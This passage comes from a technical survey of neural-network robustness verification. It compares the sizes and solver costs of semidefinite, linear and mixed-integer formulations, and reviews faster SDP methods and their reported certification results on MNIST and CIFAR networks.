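The subset inequalities improved the bound by about 15% in a few seconds. Gurobi's own cuts improved it by 18% but took about 75 times as long. Gurobi called the separation procedure only a few times, so adding more of the subset inequalities might have improved the bound further. The solver could not finish even the first linear program for the extended formulation within half an hour.

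On this network, the subset inequalities gave a better bound for little extra time. But a certificate requires a negative bound, and the average was still 255, which is much too loose to prove that a typical image is robust.

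## Counting variables and constraints

Most of the running times in the earlier sections follow from the sizes of the programs, which depend only on the network's layers. PGD-NN, the deepest of the three networks that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, is a convenient example. Its layers, usually written 784-200-100-50-10, are 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and 10 class scores.

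### One network, four formulations

All the formulas need only four numbers:

- d = 784 inputs
- N = 200 + 100 + 50 = 350 hidden neurons
- h = 50 neurons in the last hidden layer
- K = 784·200 + 200·100 + 100·50 = 181,800 weights leading into hidden neurons

The class scores need no variables, because the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

| Quantity | Formula | PGD-NN |
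|---|---|---|
| Triangle and big-M: continuous variables | d + N | 784 + 350 = 1,134 |
| SDP: side of the matrix | 1 + d + N | 1,135 |
| SDP: distinct entries | (1 + d + N)(2 + d + N)/2 | 1,135 · 1,136/2 = 644,680 |
| SDP: scalar constraints | d + 4N − h + 1 | 2,135 |
| Extended formulation: continuous variables | d + N + K | 784 + 350 + 181,800 = 182,934 |
| Subset inequalities for one neuron | 2 to the number of its inputs | 2⁷⁸⁴ in the first layer |

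The count for the triangle relaxation leaves out the pre-activation variables, since each can be replaced with its weighted sum. The relaxation has three inequalities per neuron, or 1,050 in total. The big-M formulation has four per neuron, or 1,400 in total, and adds a 0/1 variable for each neuron. These programs have few variables, but their inequalities still contain all 181,800 weights.

The SDP has 2,135 constraints. They consist of 350 conditions z ≥ 0, 350 conditions z ≥ v, 350 product conditions, one condition P[1] = 1, and 1,084 quadratic limits, one for each value that feeds a later layer (784 + 200 + 100).

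In the extended formulation, each neuron has its own copy of the previous layer and one output. Anderson and colleagues therefore count 784 + 785·200 + 201·100 + 101·50 = 182,934 continuous variables, one for each weight, hidden neuron and input. This is about 160 times as many as in the big-M formulation.

The number 2⁷⁸⁴ is about 10²³⁶. Each second-layer neuron has 2²⁰⁰ subset inequalities, or about 10⁶⁰, and each third-layer neuron has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

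All these counts assume that every neuron is unstable. Stable neurons make the programs smaller.

### The cost of one interior-point iteration

A generic solver treats the SDP as a problem over an n × n matrix X with m constraints. Each constraint has the form tr(AⱼX) = bⱼ, where Aⱼ is a fixed matrix and tr(AⱼX) is the sum of the entries of X weighted by those of Aⱼ. Adding one slack variable to each inequality puts it in this form. For PGD-NN, n = 1,135 and m = 2,135.

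An interior-point method keeps two positive definite matrices, X and a second matrix S from the dual problem, and improves both step by step. Each step requires solving m linear equations, one for each constraint. The coefficient in row i and column j is tr(AᵢXAⱼS⁻¹), and the table of these coefficients is called the Schur complement matrix. If the Aⱼ are arbitrary dense matrices, one iteration costs roughly the following:

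| Step | Operations | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Compute S as a weighted sum of the Aⱼ | mn² | 2.8 billion |
| Factor and invert X and S | n³ | 1.5 billion |
| Compute XAⱼS⁻¹ for every j | mn³ | 3.1 trillion |
| Combine each result with every Aᵢ | m²n² | 5.9 trillion |
| Factor the m × m Schur complement matrix | m³/3 | 3.2 billion |

The first term is hard to avoid. *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) reports that mn², the time needed to read all the constraint matrices once, is usually the largest term even in the running time of its own improved algorithm. The last term arises because the Schur complement matrix is normally dense. *A Semidefinite Program Solver for the Conformal Bootstrap* (2015) describes how SDPA-GMP, an established solver, computes each element of this matrix individually and then fully factorizes the matrix.

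Verification papers usually quote a much simpler figure. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives the complexity of semidefinite methods as O(n³). With m proportional to n, the two largest terms in the table would grow as n⁴, so the cubic figure needs an explanation.

The cubic estimate is correct for this SDP because its constraint matrices have low rank. Every constraint comes from a product of two linear expressions: z(z − v), (x − l)(x − u), or a linear expression times 1. Each Aⱼ is therefore built from two vectors and has rank at most two. A solver that uses this structure multiplies X and S⁻¹ by those vectors instead of by whole matrices, which reduces the trillions of operations to mn² + m²n, about 8 billion. Since m is at most about four times n, every remaining term is cubic in the size of the network.

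The constant still matters, because with four constraints per neuron, m³ is 64 times n³. *RepLAB* (2019), a paper on software that exploits symmetry in such programs, reports that factoring the Schur complement matrix dominates the running time when m is much larger than n, and that operations on the n × n matrices usually dominate otherwise. The cubic figure is for a single iteration. *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth* (2023) gives an upper bound on the number of iterations that grows like √n·log(1/ε), where ε is here the required accuracy, so the guaranteed total is closer to n³·⁵.

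Tightening the program mostly increases m. The triangle cut adds only 350 constraints to the SDP for PGD-NN. Using all the product cuts of Lan and colleagues would add roughly 100,000, and factoring the Schur complement matrix would then take about 100,000 times as long, so they add only a fraction of the cuts. Specialised methods can avoid the dependence on m. When the solution has low rank, the method in *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming* (2024) takes n³ time per step, whether there are 20n constraints or n(n − 1)/2.

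### Memory

Memory is not an obstacle for PGD-NN. At 8 bytes per number, the full 1,135 × 1,135 matrix takes 10 MB and the Schur complement matrix takes 36 MB.

The largest network that Chiu and colleagues verify, ConvLarge, has about 65,000 neurons. A matrix with 65,000 rows and columns has about 4.2 billion entries and takes 34 GB. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix would save 17 GB, but an interior-point method needs several matrices of this size at once. The Schur complement matrix is larger. At four constraints per neuron, the number of constraints m is about 260,000, so the matrix's m² entries take 540 GB. Factoring it takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per iteration, almost two million times as many as for PGD-NN.

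Computing time limits semidefinite methods before memory does. Chiu and colleagues call these methods computationally prohibitive above 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration. At that size, the matrix itself would take only 0.8 GB of memory.

### Convolutional networks

ConvLarge has 2.47 million parameters and 65,000 neurons, about 14 times as many parameters as PGD-NN and nearly 190 times as many neurons. The ratios differ because convolutional layers share weights across positions in the image, but each position produces a separate neuron with its own value. The SDP's matrix has a row and a column for each neuron.

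In the small classifier of Anderson and colleagues, for example, the first layer has four filters, each covering a 4 × 4 patch, so it has 64 weights apart from the constants. The filters move across the 28 × 28 image in steps of two pixels and fit into 13 positions in each direction, so these 64 weights produce 4 · 13 · 13 = 676 neurons.

A fully connected layer with 676 neurons on the same image would have 529,984 weights, but its SDP matrix would be the same size as the convolutional layer's. The other formulations benefit from the small patches. In the extended formulation, a neuron needs copies of only the 16 inputs it reads, so the layer adds 10,816 copies instead of 529,984. The triangle relaxation and bound propagation also handle only the non-zero weights. Convolution therefore increases the computation that the semidefinite relaxation needs relative to the other methods, on the most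 common type of network for image classification.

### Every class and every image

With ten classes, the nine programs for an image have the same constraints but different objectives. With 1,000 classes, there would be 999 programs. A verifier can stop early only if a program fails to give a negative bound.

Each image has a different input box and therefore different limits on every neuron, so all the constraints change from one image to the next. Certifying 1,000 images of digits can take 9,000 semidefinite programs, one for each incorrect class of each image. Linear programs also have to be solved once per class, but the simplex method can start from the solution for the previous class, which remains feasible because only the objective changes. Interior-point methods benefit much less from starting at a previous solution, because they need to start well inside the feasible set and an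 optimal matrix lies on its boundary.

### Polynomial but dense, exponential but unwritten

In practice, a generic solver has more trouble with the SDP than with the subset inequalities, even though the formulas in the table alone make the subset inequalities look intractable and the SDP manageable.

The SDP's size grows only with the square of the number of neurons, but the solver has to handle the whole matrix from the first iteration. The constraints involve the first row of the matrix, the diagonal, and the products of neurons in neighbouring layers. For PGD-NN these are 184,069 entries, or 29% of the total. The other 71% appear in neither these constraints nor the objective, but the whole matrix, including those entries, must be positive semidefinite. Leaving out some constraints reduces m but not n.

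The subset family, by contrast, has exponentially many inequalities but describes a problem of moderate size. The extended formulation gives exactly the same bound with 182,934 continuous variables, and removing the copies produces the exponential number of inequalities. A solver never lists the whole family. Separation takes only 181,800 comparisons for all of PGD-NN, about as much work as classifying one image, and each round adds at most 350 inequalities, one per neuron.

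The total solving time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time for each linear program. The variable and constraint counts don't predict how many rounds a given network needs. Each round adds inequalities to the linear program, and an inequality for a first-layer neuron can involve all 784 inputs. Ten rounds could add 3,500 inequalities with about 1.8 million coefficients to a program that started with 1,134 continuous variables.

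### Interior-point vanishing

Ueda and colleagues found that solvers fail on deep networks even when the semidefinite program is small. They argue that heavy computation is not the most fundamental reason semidefinite verification has been limited to small networks.

An interior-point method moves through positive definite matrices, whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. It needs the program to be strictly feasible, meaning that at least one such matrix satisfies the constraints. If both the program and its dual are strictly feasible, they have the same optimal value, so the solver stops when the gap between their objective values is nearly zero. Without strict feasibility, the gap may never close, and rounding errors can lead to wrong optimal values.

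A single neuron can remove strict feasibility. If the program limits a neuron's output to at most 0, the quadratic constraint forces P[z²] to be 0. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue, so no feasible matrix is positive definite.

To measure how close a program comes to this, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can take. A positive result means that the program is strictly feasible. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, and arithmetic with 512 bits. In a second experiment, they ran the verification programs themselves on full-size MNIST images with ordinary precision, 50 programs for each depth, and counted a program as solved if the gap fell below 10⁻⁶. The table combines the two experiments:

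| Layers | Smallest eigenvalue, at best | Original SDP solved | With triangle cut | Without limits on hidden neurons | With tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
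| 12 | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| 16 | −1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 0% | 66% | 24% |

Every two additional layers shrink the eigenvalue by a factor of 10 to 25, until it is indistinguishable from zero. Matrix size cannot explain the failures, because a network with 16 layers of 20 neurons gives a matrix of side 1,105, slightly smaller than the one for PGD-NN. The triangle cut makes the program tighter but harder to solve, since every added constraint can only shrink the interior of the feasible set.

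It is less clear why depth has this effect. Ueda and colleagues point out that no fast method finds every inactive neuron in advance, but their proof concerns neurons whose limit in the program is exactly 0, which they had already removed. An inactive neuron that the preprocessing misses has a positive limit, and the SDP can still allow it a small positive output. Their second result shows that the smallest eigenvalue is at most a multiple of the squared length of each neuron's weight vector, including its constant, so one neuron with small weights is enough to make the eigenvalue small. A deeper network has more neurons that might cause this, though the bound does not predict the rate in the table.

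The negative values must be numerical errors. Every real input gives a feasible matrix with no negative eigenvalue, so the true result is at least 0. The measurements show that the feasible set is too thin for a solver to work in, but not whether its interior is empty.

### Remedies for vanishing interiors

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the program, and two helped. One lets each neuron's product condition deviate from zero by up to 0.01. The other removes the upper and lower limits on hidden neurons and keeps only those on the input. The original SDP failed on 41% of the test programs, and removing the limits solved 88% of these.

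The other three changes made little difference. One replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.01 for negative inputs. The other two rescaled the matrix or the network's weights, a common treatment for badly conditioned programs. At ten layers, none solved more than 8%.

Removing constraints can only loosen the bound. The tolerance of 0.01 loosened it considerably, while removing the limits on hidden neurons had little effect. However, that comparison covers only the programs that every method solved, which excludes almost all networks with ten or more layers, so it doesn't measure bound quality at the depths where the change is needed.

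Ueda and colleagues also tested four networks from earlier verification papers, with one program each, and concluded that the problem affects all four, but the evidence is mixed. For two networks with two layers, the eigenvalue was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, both larger than the average for the two-layer networks that did not have the problem above. The other two networks, one of which has nine layers, had values at or below zero.

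A solver that tolerates small constraint violations may return a solution where a stricter one fails, but such violations are a problem for a certificate. Ueda and colleagues decided against MOSEK, the solver used in 2018, because its settings allow these violations, including slightly negative eigenvalues. They observed equality constraints that were off by about 10⁻⁵. In principle, facial reduction can rewrite the program in a smaller space where an interior exists. Ueda and colleagues did not try it because it requires solving more semidefinite programs, which may have numerical problems too.

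### Where exact solving stops

The number of unstable neurons matters more for an exact solver than the number of continuous variables, because the solver may have to branch on each unstable neuron. The big-M model of PGD-NN has at most 350 binary variables, which is small for a mixed integer program, but networks of about this size can already be too hard for exact solvers.

On the 200-neuron networks that Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver left about 2% of the images undecided at ε = 0.03 and 18% at ε = 0.1. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable and loosens the triangle relaxation, so the solver has more branches to explore and prunes fewer of them.

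Training also affects how large a network can be solved exactly. In tests by Anderson and colleagues, L1 regularization reduced the number of problems that default big-M left unfinished from 79 to 30. They note that difficulty can vary dramatically between networks with the same architecture, so no single number of neurons marks the limit.

Most recent work on much larger networks uses inexact methods. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the same choice that the counts above suggest, between a big-M model with a weak relaxation and an extended formulation that becomes prohibitively large. They test networks with 2 to 8 hidden layers of 100 to 10,000 neurons. With 1,000 inputs, the largest has 80,000 ReLUs and about 710 million weights, so the extended formulation would need more than 710 million continuous variables.

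Tong and colleagues compare only local search methods on these networks. Such methods move from one input to a better one and return the best they find. The paper cites earlier tests in which a local search method scaled better than running the commercial solver Gurobi on the whole model. Its own benchmark includes no exact solver, so it does not measure where exact solving becomes impractical. The benchmark also uses networks with random, untrained weights. Most importantly, local search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so in verification it can serve as an attack but cannot certify an input.

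## Solving the semidefinite program at lower cost

A generic interior-point solver works on the whole matrix P at every step. But any negative upper bound is enough for a certificate, and most entries of P appear in no constraint. Researchers have used these two facts to avoid the dense solve by searching for a bound without forming P, splitting P into blocks, or storing a thin factor of it.

### A bound from any set of multipliers

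In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) work on the dual problem. As in the S-procedure, they write each constraint as a quantity that is at least 0, multiply it by a non-negative number, and add the results to the margin. Any upper bound on this sum is also an upper bound on the margin, whichever non-negative multipliers they choose.

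Take a single neuron z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and maximise z. With multiplier 1 for z(x − z) ≥ 0 and multiplier ½ for 1 − x² ≥ 0, the sum is

z + z(x − z) + ½(1 − x²) = 1 − ½(1 − z)² − ½(x − z)².

The two squares can only lower the value, so z is at most 1, which is the true maximum.

With other multipliers, the quadratic part may be positive for some vectors, but its largest eigenvalue limits how positive it can get. Let u be the vector (1, x, z), or for a whole network the vector of 1, all inputs and all neurons. The sum then has the form k + uᵀAu, where k is a number and A a symmetric matrix, and both depend on the multipliers. The term uᵀAu is at most |u|² times the largest eigenvalue of A, or at most 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. After rescaling, each of the N inputs and neurons lies between −1 and 1, so |u|² is at most N + 1. This gives

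margin ≤ k + (N + 1) · max(0, largest eigenvalue of A).

In the example, k = 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 0. Because the first entry of u is always 1, we can move any amount between k and the top left entry of A. Lowering k to 0.9 this way raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.037, so the bound becomes 0.9 + 3 · 0.037 = 1.01, which is still valid but slightly worse than the earlier bound of 1.

The remaining problem is to minimise this bound over non-negative multipliers, with no requirement that a matrix be positive semidefinite. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the minimum equals the bound from Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP. A verifier can stop before reaching the minimum, as soon as the bound is negative.

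### Eigenvectors without the matrix

Each iteration first finds the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. This vector is a combination of input and neuron values that the current multipliers don't penalise enough. The method raises the multipliers of the constraints the vector violates, lowers those of the constraints it strictly satisfies, and sets any negative multiplier to 0.

Dathathri and colleagues find the eigenvector with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of A with vectors. Since A contains the second derivatives of the sum above, automatic differentiation computes each product with roughly twice the work of one forward and backward pass through the network. The method never stores A or expands convolutions into large matrices filled mostly with zeros. Memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons, and the computation runs on the same graphics processors (GPUs)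 as training.

The bound is valid at every iteration only if the eigenvalue is exact. Lanczos approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping it early can give a bound that is slightly too low. Dathathri and colleagues therefore recompute the eigenvalue with an exact method before they report a certificate. On a large convolutional network, the exact method takes 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds per iteration for Lanczos. It also needs the full matrix, which takes up several gigabytes for 20,000 neurons, so memory use is linear only during the search.

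Unlike interior-point methods, the first-order method does not reach high precision in few iterations. It also needs tuning. Dathathri and colleagues found adaptive optimisers such as Adam necessary, and they got better results on some networks by using separate step sizes for the multipliers of the quadratic ReLU constraints.

### What the first-order method certified

Dathathri and colleagues tested the three MNIST networks from 2018 and several convolutional networks, none of them trained to suit their verifier. CNN-A has about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 parameters, and CNN-B has about 20,000 neurons and 2 million parameters. These are some of the results on 500 test images:

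| Network | ε | Withstood PGD | Linear program | First-order SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-NN | 0.1 | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| LP-NN | 0.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Grad-NN | 0.1 | 86.4% | 39.5% | 85.2% |
| CNN-A, MNIST | 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CNN-A, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

The interior-point solver had certified 82% on PGD-NN in 2018. The improvement to 91.0% comes from tighter limits on the neurons, which Dathathri and colleagues computed with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. It does not come from the new solver, whose bounds were slightly worse than the interior-point solver's on a sample of the same problems.

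One comparison in their results is probably wrong. On an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the first-order method certified 79.2% at ε = 0.1, and they list 34.4% for an exact mixed integer solver. But Salman and colleagues, who trained the network, reported 34.37% as that solver's upper limit on the *error*, which would mean that it certified about 66%, still less than the semidefinite bound.

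On one P100 GPU, the longest runs took about 15 minutes for a fully connected network and 3 hours for a convolutional one, but most finished sooner.

The gap between the attack and the certificate is 13 points for CNN-A on CIFAR-10 and 31 points for CNN-B. Dathathri and colleagues saw it widen further in preliminary tests on larger networks. Either the relaxation becomes looser with size or the optimiser stops further from the minimum, but their experiments don't show which. When Batten and colleagues reran the method, it certified 84% on PGD-NN, 78% on LP-NN and only 64% on Grad-NN. On four deeper networks, it certified no image within the iteration limit. They attribute this to the method's sensitivity to settings such as step sizes.

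The method also handles quadratic objectives, which a linear program would first have to relax. Dathathri and colleagues used it on a network of about 10,000 neurons that reconstructs digits from a short code. They bounded the squared reconstruction error when the code changes slightly. The method certified changes roughly 50 times as large as interval propagation did.

### Splitting the matrix into blocks

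The SDP's constraints use products of neuron values only within a layer or between neighbouring layers. Batten and colleagues therefore replace the matrix P with one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, built from the vector (1, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁), where xᵢ holds the values of layer i. Consecutive matrices share a layer, and extra equations set all their entries for that layer equal, including the products.

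This split is lossless, which we can see by treating the entries as dot products. Each block assigns a vector to each of its rows. If two blocks agree on all shared entries, the shared vectors have the same lengths and angles in both, so we can rotate one block's vectors until the shared ones coincide. Repeating this along the whole network gives one set of vectors, whose dot products fill in the missing entries of P. No constraint involves those entries, so they can take any values.

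The argument works because the layers form a chain. It can fail if they form a ring. For example, four unit vectors can satisfy any one of the conditions a = b, b = c, c = d and d = −a, but not all four together. In general, the graph of required products must be chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. A chain is chordal because it has no cycles.

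PGD-NN, with layers 784-200-100-50-10, splits into three blocks.

| Matrix | Side |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 + 784 + 200 + 100 + 50 = 1,135 |
| Input and first hidden layer | 1 + 784 + 200 = 985 |
| First and second hidden layers | 1 + 200 + 100 = 301 |
| Second and third hidden layers | 1 + 100 + 50 = 151 |

If the work for each matrix grows with the cube of its side, the split reduces the work by only about a third, because the 784 inputs stay together in one block. The reduction is larger for deeper networks. For the 9×100 network, the split replaces a matrix of side 1,585 with one block of side 885 and seven of side 201, which reduces the sum of the cubes by a factor of about five.

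However, the blocks for PGD-NN need about 25,000 equations to keep their shared entries equal, while the original program had 2,135 constraints in total. Merging neighbouring blocks removes some of these equations but makes the matrices larger. Batten and colleagues use a software package to decide which blocks to merge, and this choice does not affect the bound.

They also tried requiring the blocks to agree only on the neuron values and not on their products. PGD-NN then needs just 300 such equations. But the shared vectors can now have different lengths and angles in the two blocks, so they no longer fit together and the bound becomes looser. It remains at least as tight as the triangle relaxation, though often not by much:

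| Network | Linear program | Blocks agree on values only | Blocks agree on all shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-NN | 65% | 72%, 81 s | 91%, 160 s |
| 6×100 | 21% | 24%, 31 s | 75%, 545 s |
| 6×200 | 30% | 33%, 89 s | 92%, 2,133 s |
| 9×200 | 27% | 27%, 131 s | 42%, 1,874 s |

On the last three networks, almost all of the improvement over the linear program depends on the shared products.

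### How much of the speed-up comes from splitting

Batten and colleagues also timed the original SDP on their own machine, using three images per network. Their version was 25 times as fast on PGD-NN and about 10 times as fast on 9×200. It was also 200 times as fast on LP-NN and 5 times as fast on Grad-NN, even though these two networks have a single hidden layer and so nothing to split between layers.

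The speed-up on those two networks must have other sources. One is that Batten and colleagues delete inactive neurons, and LP-NN has more stable neurons than Grad-NN. Another may be how they translate the program into the solver's format. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021), a survey, reports that exploiting sparsity cut the time by two orders of magnitude on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but by the cubic estimate, splitting that network by layers would save only about a fifth of the time.

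### Specifications that link input and output

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, found the same layered structure in the quadratic-constraint program of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, usually called DeepSDP. The large matrix in DeepSDP is made up of multipliers, and its entries for distant layers are zero, so one can write it as a sum of smaller semidefinite matrices. They report a significant speed-up without loss of accuracy.

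Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) write in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* that this version excludes properties that relate the output to the input, such as "the output is at most twice as long as the input". Such a property links the last layer to the first, which turns the chain of layers into a ring. They add the last hidden layer to every block, which makes the graph chordal again, and prove that this split is lossless for any quadratic property. For PGD-NN it would give two blocks of sides 1,035 and 351.

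They then split each block once more. A certificate from this second split is always valid, but they only conjecture that the split loses nothing. They saw no loss in their experiments.

Their test networks simulate a cart that balances a pole. Each copy of the network predicts one time step, and chaining copies produces deep networks. With three copies, which have 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons, the unsplit program ran out of memory on a machine with 692 GB. With the second split, the tests reached 30 copies, or 120 hidden layers and 4,800 neurons.

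The formulation given to the solver again mattered as much as the split. Rewriting the unsplit program in its dual form with a standard software package often made it more than ten times as fast to solve. It then outperformed the first split in nearly all the tests on the 40-neuron networks, and the second split on shallow ones. Xue and colleagues had expected no gain from this, because the solver works on both forms at once. They also note that their method doesn't divide wide layers.

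### Low-rank factorization

In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) write P as VVᵀ, where V has one row for each row of P but only r columns. Every matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the hardest constraint holds automatically. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, setting r = 10 reduces the number of variables from about 486,000 to fewer than 10,000.

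The rows of V are the vectors from the dot-product picture, restricted to r dimensions. When r = 1, they all lie on one line, and the problem is the original verification problem. When r equals the number of rows, the problem is the full SDP. Values of r in between give relaxations at least as tight as the SDP. In the two-neuron network, the SDP's optimal vectors already lie in a plane, so r = 2 gives the same 2.41ε.

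The constraints are now quadratic in V, and the problem is no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local maximum whose value is below the global one. That value is not an upper bound, so it cannot be used as a certificate.

A separate check restores the certificate. A standard nonlinear solver returns a multiplier for each constraint with its solution. Chiu and Zhang set negative multipliers on inequality constraints to 0, then insert all the multipliers into a bound of the same type as Dathathri and colleagues', a constant plus a correction from one eigenvalue. This bound is valid for any multipliers that are nonnegative on the inequality constraints, even if the solver stopped at a point that isn't optimal.

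If the correction is nearly zero, the certified bound almost equals the solver's value, which must then be close to the global maximum. Otherwise, the eigenvector gives a direction that improves the solution, so Chiu and Zhang add a column to V, move the solution in that direction and solve again. In their experiments, a rank of at most 10 was enough to reduce the gap to about 10⁻⁸. A guarantee would require a rank on the order of √n, where n is the number of inputs and neurons, which would cancel much of the reduction in computation. The theory also assumes that the solver does not get stuck at the corner of a ReLU, where the pre-activation is exactly zero.

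The factorization saves computation, but it cannot make the certified bound tighter than the SDP's own bound, even when the true maximum of the rank-r problem is lower. This is because all the rank-r problems have the same dual as the convex SDP.

Chiu and Zhang tested three of Salman and colleagues' networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The main tests allow every input within a given Euclidean distance of the image, a condition that an SDP can express as a single quadratic constraint. They compared their method with the triangle program and with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier based on bound propagation that won the international verification competition in 2021 and 2022. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 and the average time per image:

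| Training, distance | Withstood PGD | Low-rank SDP with neuron limits | Low-rank SDP without them | α,β-CROWN | Triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762, 47 s | 757, 28 s | 672, 24 s | 209, 8 s |
| adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411, 56 s | 392, 20 s | 248, 138 s | 11, 11 s |
| against the linear relaxation, 1.0 | 755 | 730, 218 s | 708, 29 s | 641, 10 s | 411, 16 s |
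| ordinary, 0.5 | 732 | 696, 127 s | 534, 27 s | 424, 159 s | 232, 16 s |

Only 12 images remain undecided in the first row. The limits on hidden neurons matter little for the adversarially trained network but account for 162 images on the ordinarily trained one. The experiments ran on an Apple laptop, and α,β-CROWN stopped after 300 seconds. Its bound propagation can run in parallel on a GPU, so it might have certified more images in that time on other hardware.

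### One program for all classes

All these methods solve a separate problem for each wrong class. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines these problems into one. It gives each wrong class j a variable βⱼ, which is 1 if j has the largest margin and 0 otherwise. The objective is the sum of the margins, each multiplied by its βⱼ, and the βⱼ must add up to 1. The maximum is then the largest margin of any wrong class, so a negative bound on it certifies the image against all of them.

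The objective contains products of βⱼ with the neurons of the last hidden layer, so the last block of the layer-wise SDP gets one more row for each wrong class. The relaxation allows fractional values of βⱼ, which mix several classes. Boyer and colleagues add inequalities to limit this mixing, and they also add the product cuts of Lan and colleagues. Solving only one program per image lets them include 60% to 100% of the product cuts, while their class-by-class comparison uses 10%.

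Boyer and colleagues also remove neurons that are always active by substituting each one's weighted sum into the next layer. This creates products between layers that are not neighbours, which no block contains. They replace these products with linear upper and lower bounds, which makes the program smaller but the relaxation looser.

They trained their own versions of the 9×100 and 9×200 networks, and a network for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and its average time per image. The times for the two class-by-class methods on CIFAR-100 come from a single image.

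| Network | All classes at once | Class by class, with product cuts | Class by class, layer-wise SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100, ε = 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| 9×200, ε = 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | –, 92,776 s | –, 72,136 s |

With 100 classes, the combined program takes 35 minutes and the layer-wise SDP takes 20 hours. With ten classes, the layer-wise SDP is 6 to 11 times faster than the combined program, and on 9×100 it also certifies more images. Boyer and colleagues write that the layer-wise SDP's time grows exponentially with the number of classes, but it solves one program per class, so its time should grow roughly in proportion to that number. In another test, with 5 to 67 classes of letters, digits and clothing, the combined program's time stayed stable,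 while the class-by-class method with product cuts took steeply more time as classes were added.

The CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence about accurate classifiers, because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is about a quarter of one brightness step.

Lan and colleagues reported 70% for the 9×100 network with product cuts, possibly at a radius smaller than 0.026. The 9×100 row shows that Boyer and colleagues certified 41 images at 0.026 both with and without the cuts. This makes the smaller radius a more likely explanation for much of the 70%, although Boyer and colleagues used fewer cuts and a reproduction of the network.

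### The largest networks so far

The first-order dual method has handled the largest networks of these approaches, up to CNN-B with 20,000 neurons, but it certified only about half of the CNN-B images that withstood the attack. The largest networks tested with layer-wise splitting are Lan and colleagues' two MNIST networks, which each have seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and the deepest is the 120-layer network in Xue and colleagues' simulation. Chiu and Zhang's main experiments stop at 200 hidden neurons. Boyer and colleagues reach 100 classes, and their larger MNIST network has 1,600 hidden neurons. All of these networks are much smaller than the 65,000-neuron ConvLarge, which Chiu and colleagues verify with a form of bound propagation.

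## Linear bounds derived from the semidefinite relaxation

The semidefinite program (SDP) for a single layer can be simple enough to solve by hand. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) uses such a solution in bound propagation, so it never solves a large SDP. It is designed for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, for which ordinary bound propagation gives especially loose bounds.

### A box around a ball

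Under a Euclidean limit, the permitted inputs form the ball |x − x̄| ≤ ρ. An attacker who changes one coordinate by ρ cannot change any other, whereas in a box every coordinate can reach its limit at once.

The last step of bound propagation is exact for a ball, where the maximum of a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + b is its value at the centre plus ρ·|a|. The bound becomes loose earlier, when the method replaces each ReLU with a line. Each line depends only on its own neuron's limits, so the layer's lines hold for every combination of values within those limits. These combinations form a box, and the ball reaches only part of it.

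In d dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball of radius ρ are √d·ρ away from the centre. That is 28 times the radius for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 55 times for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The bounds can also be too loose by a factor of √d.

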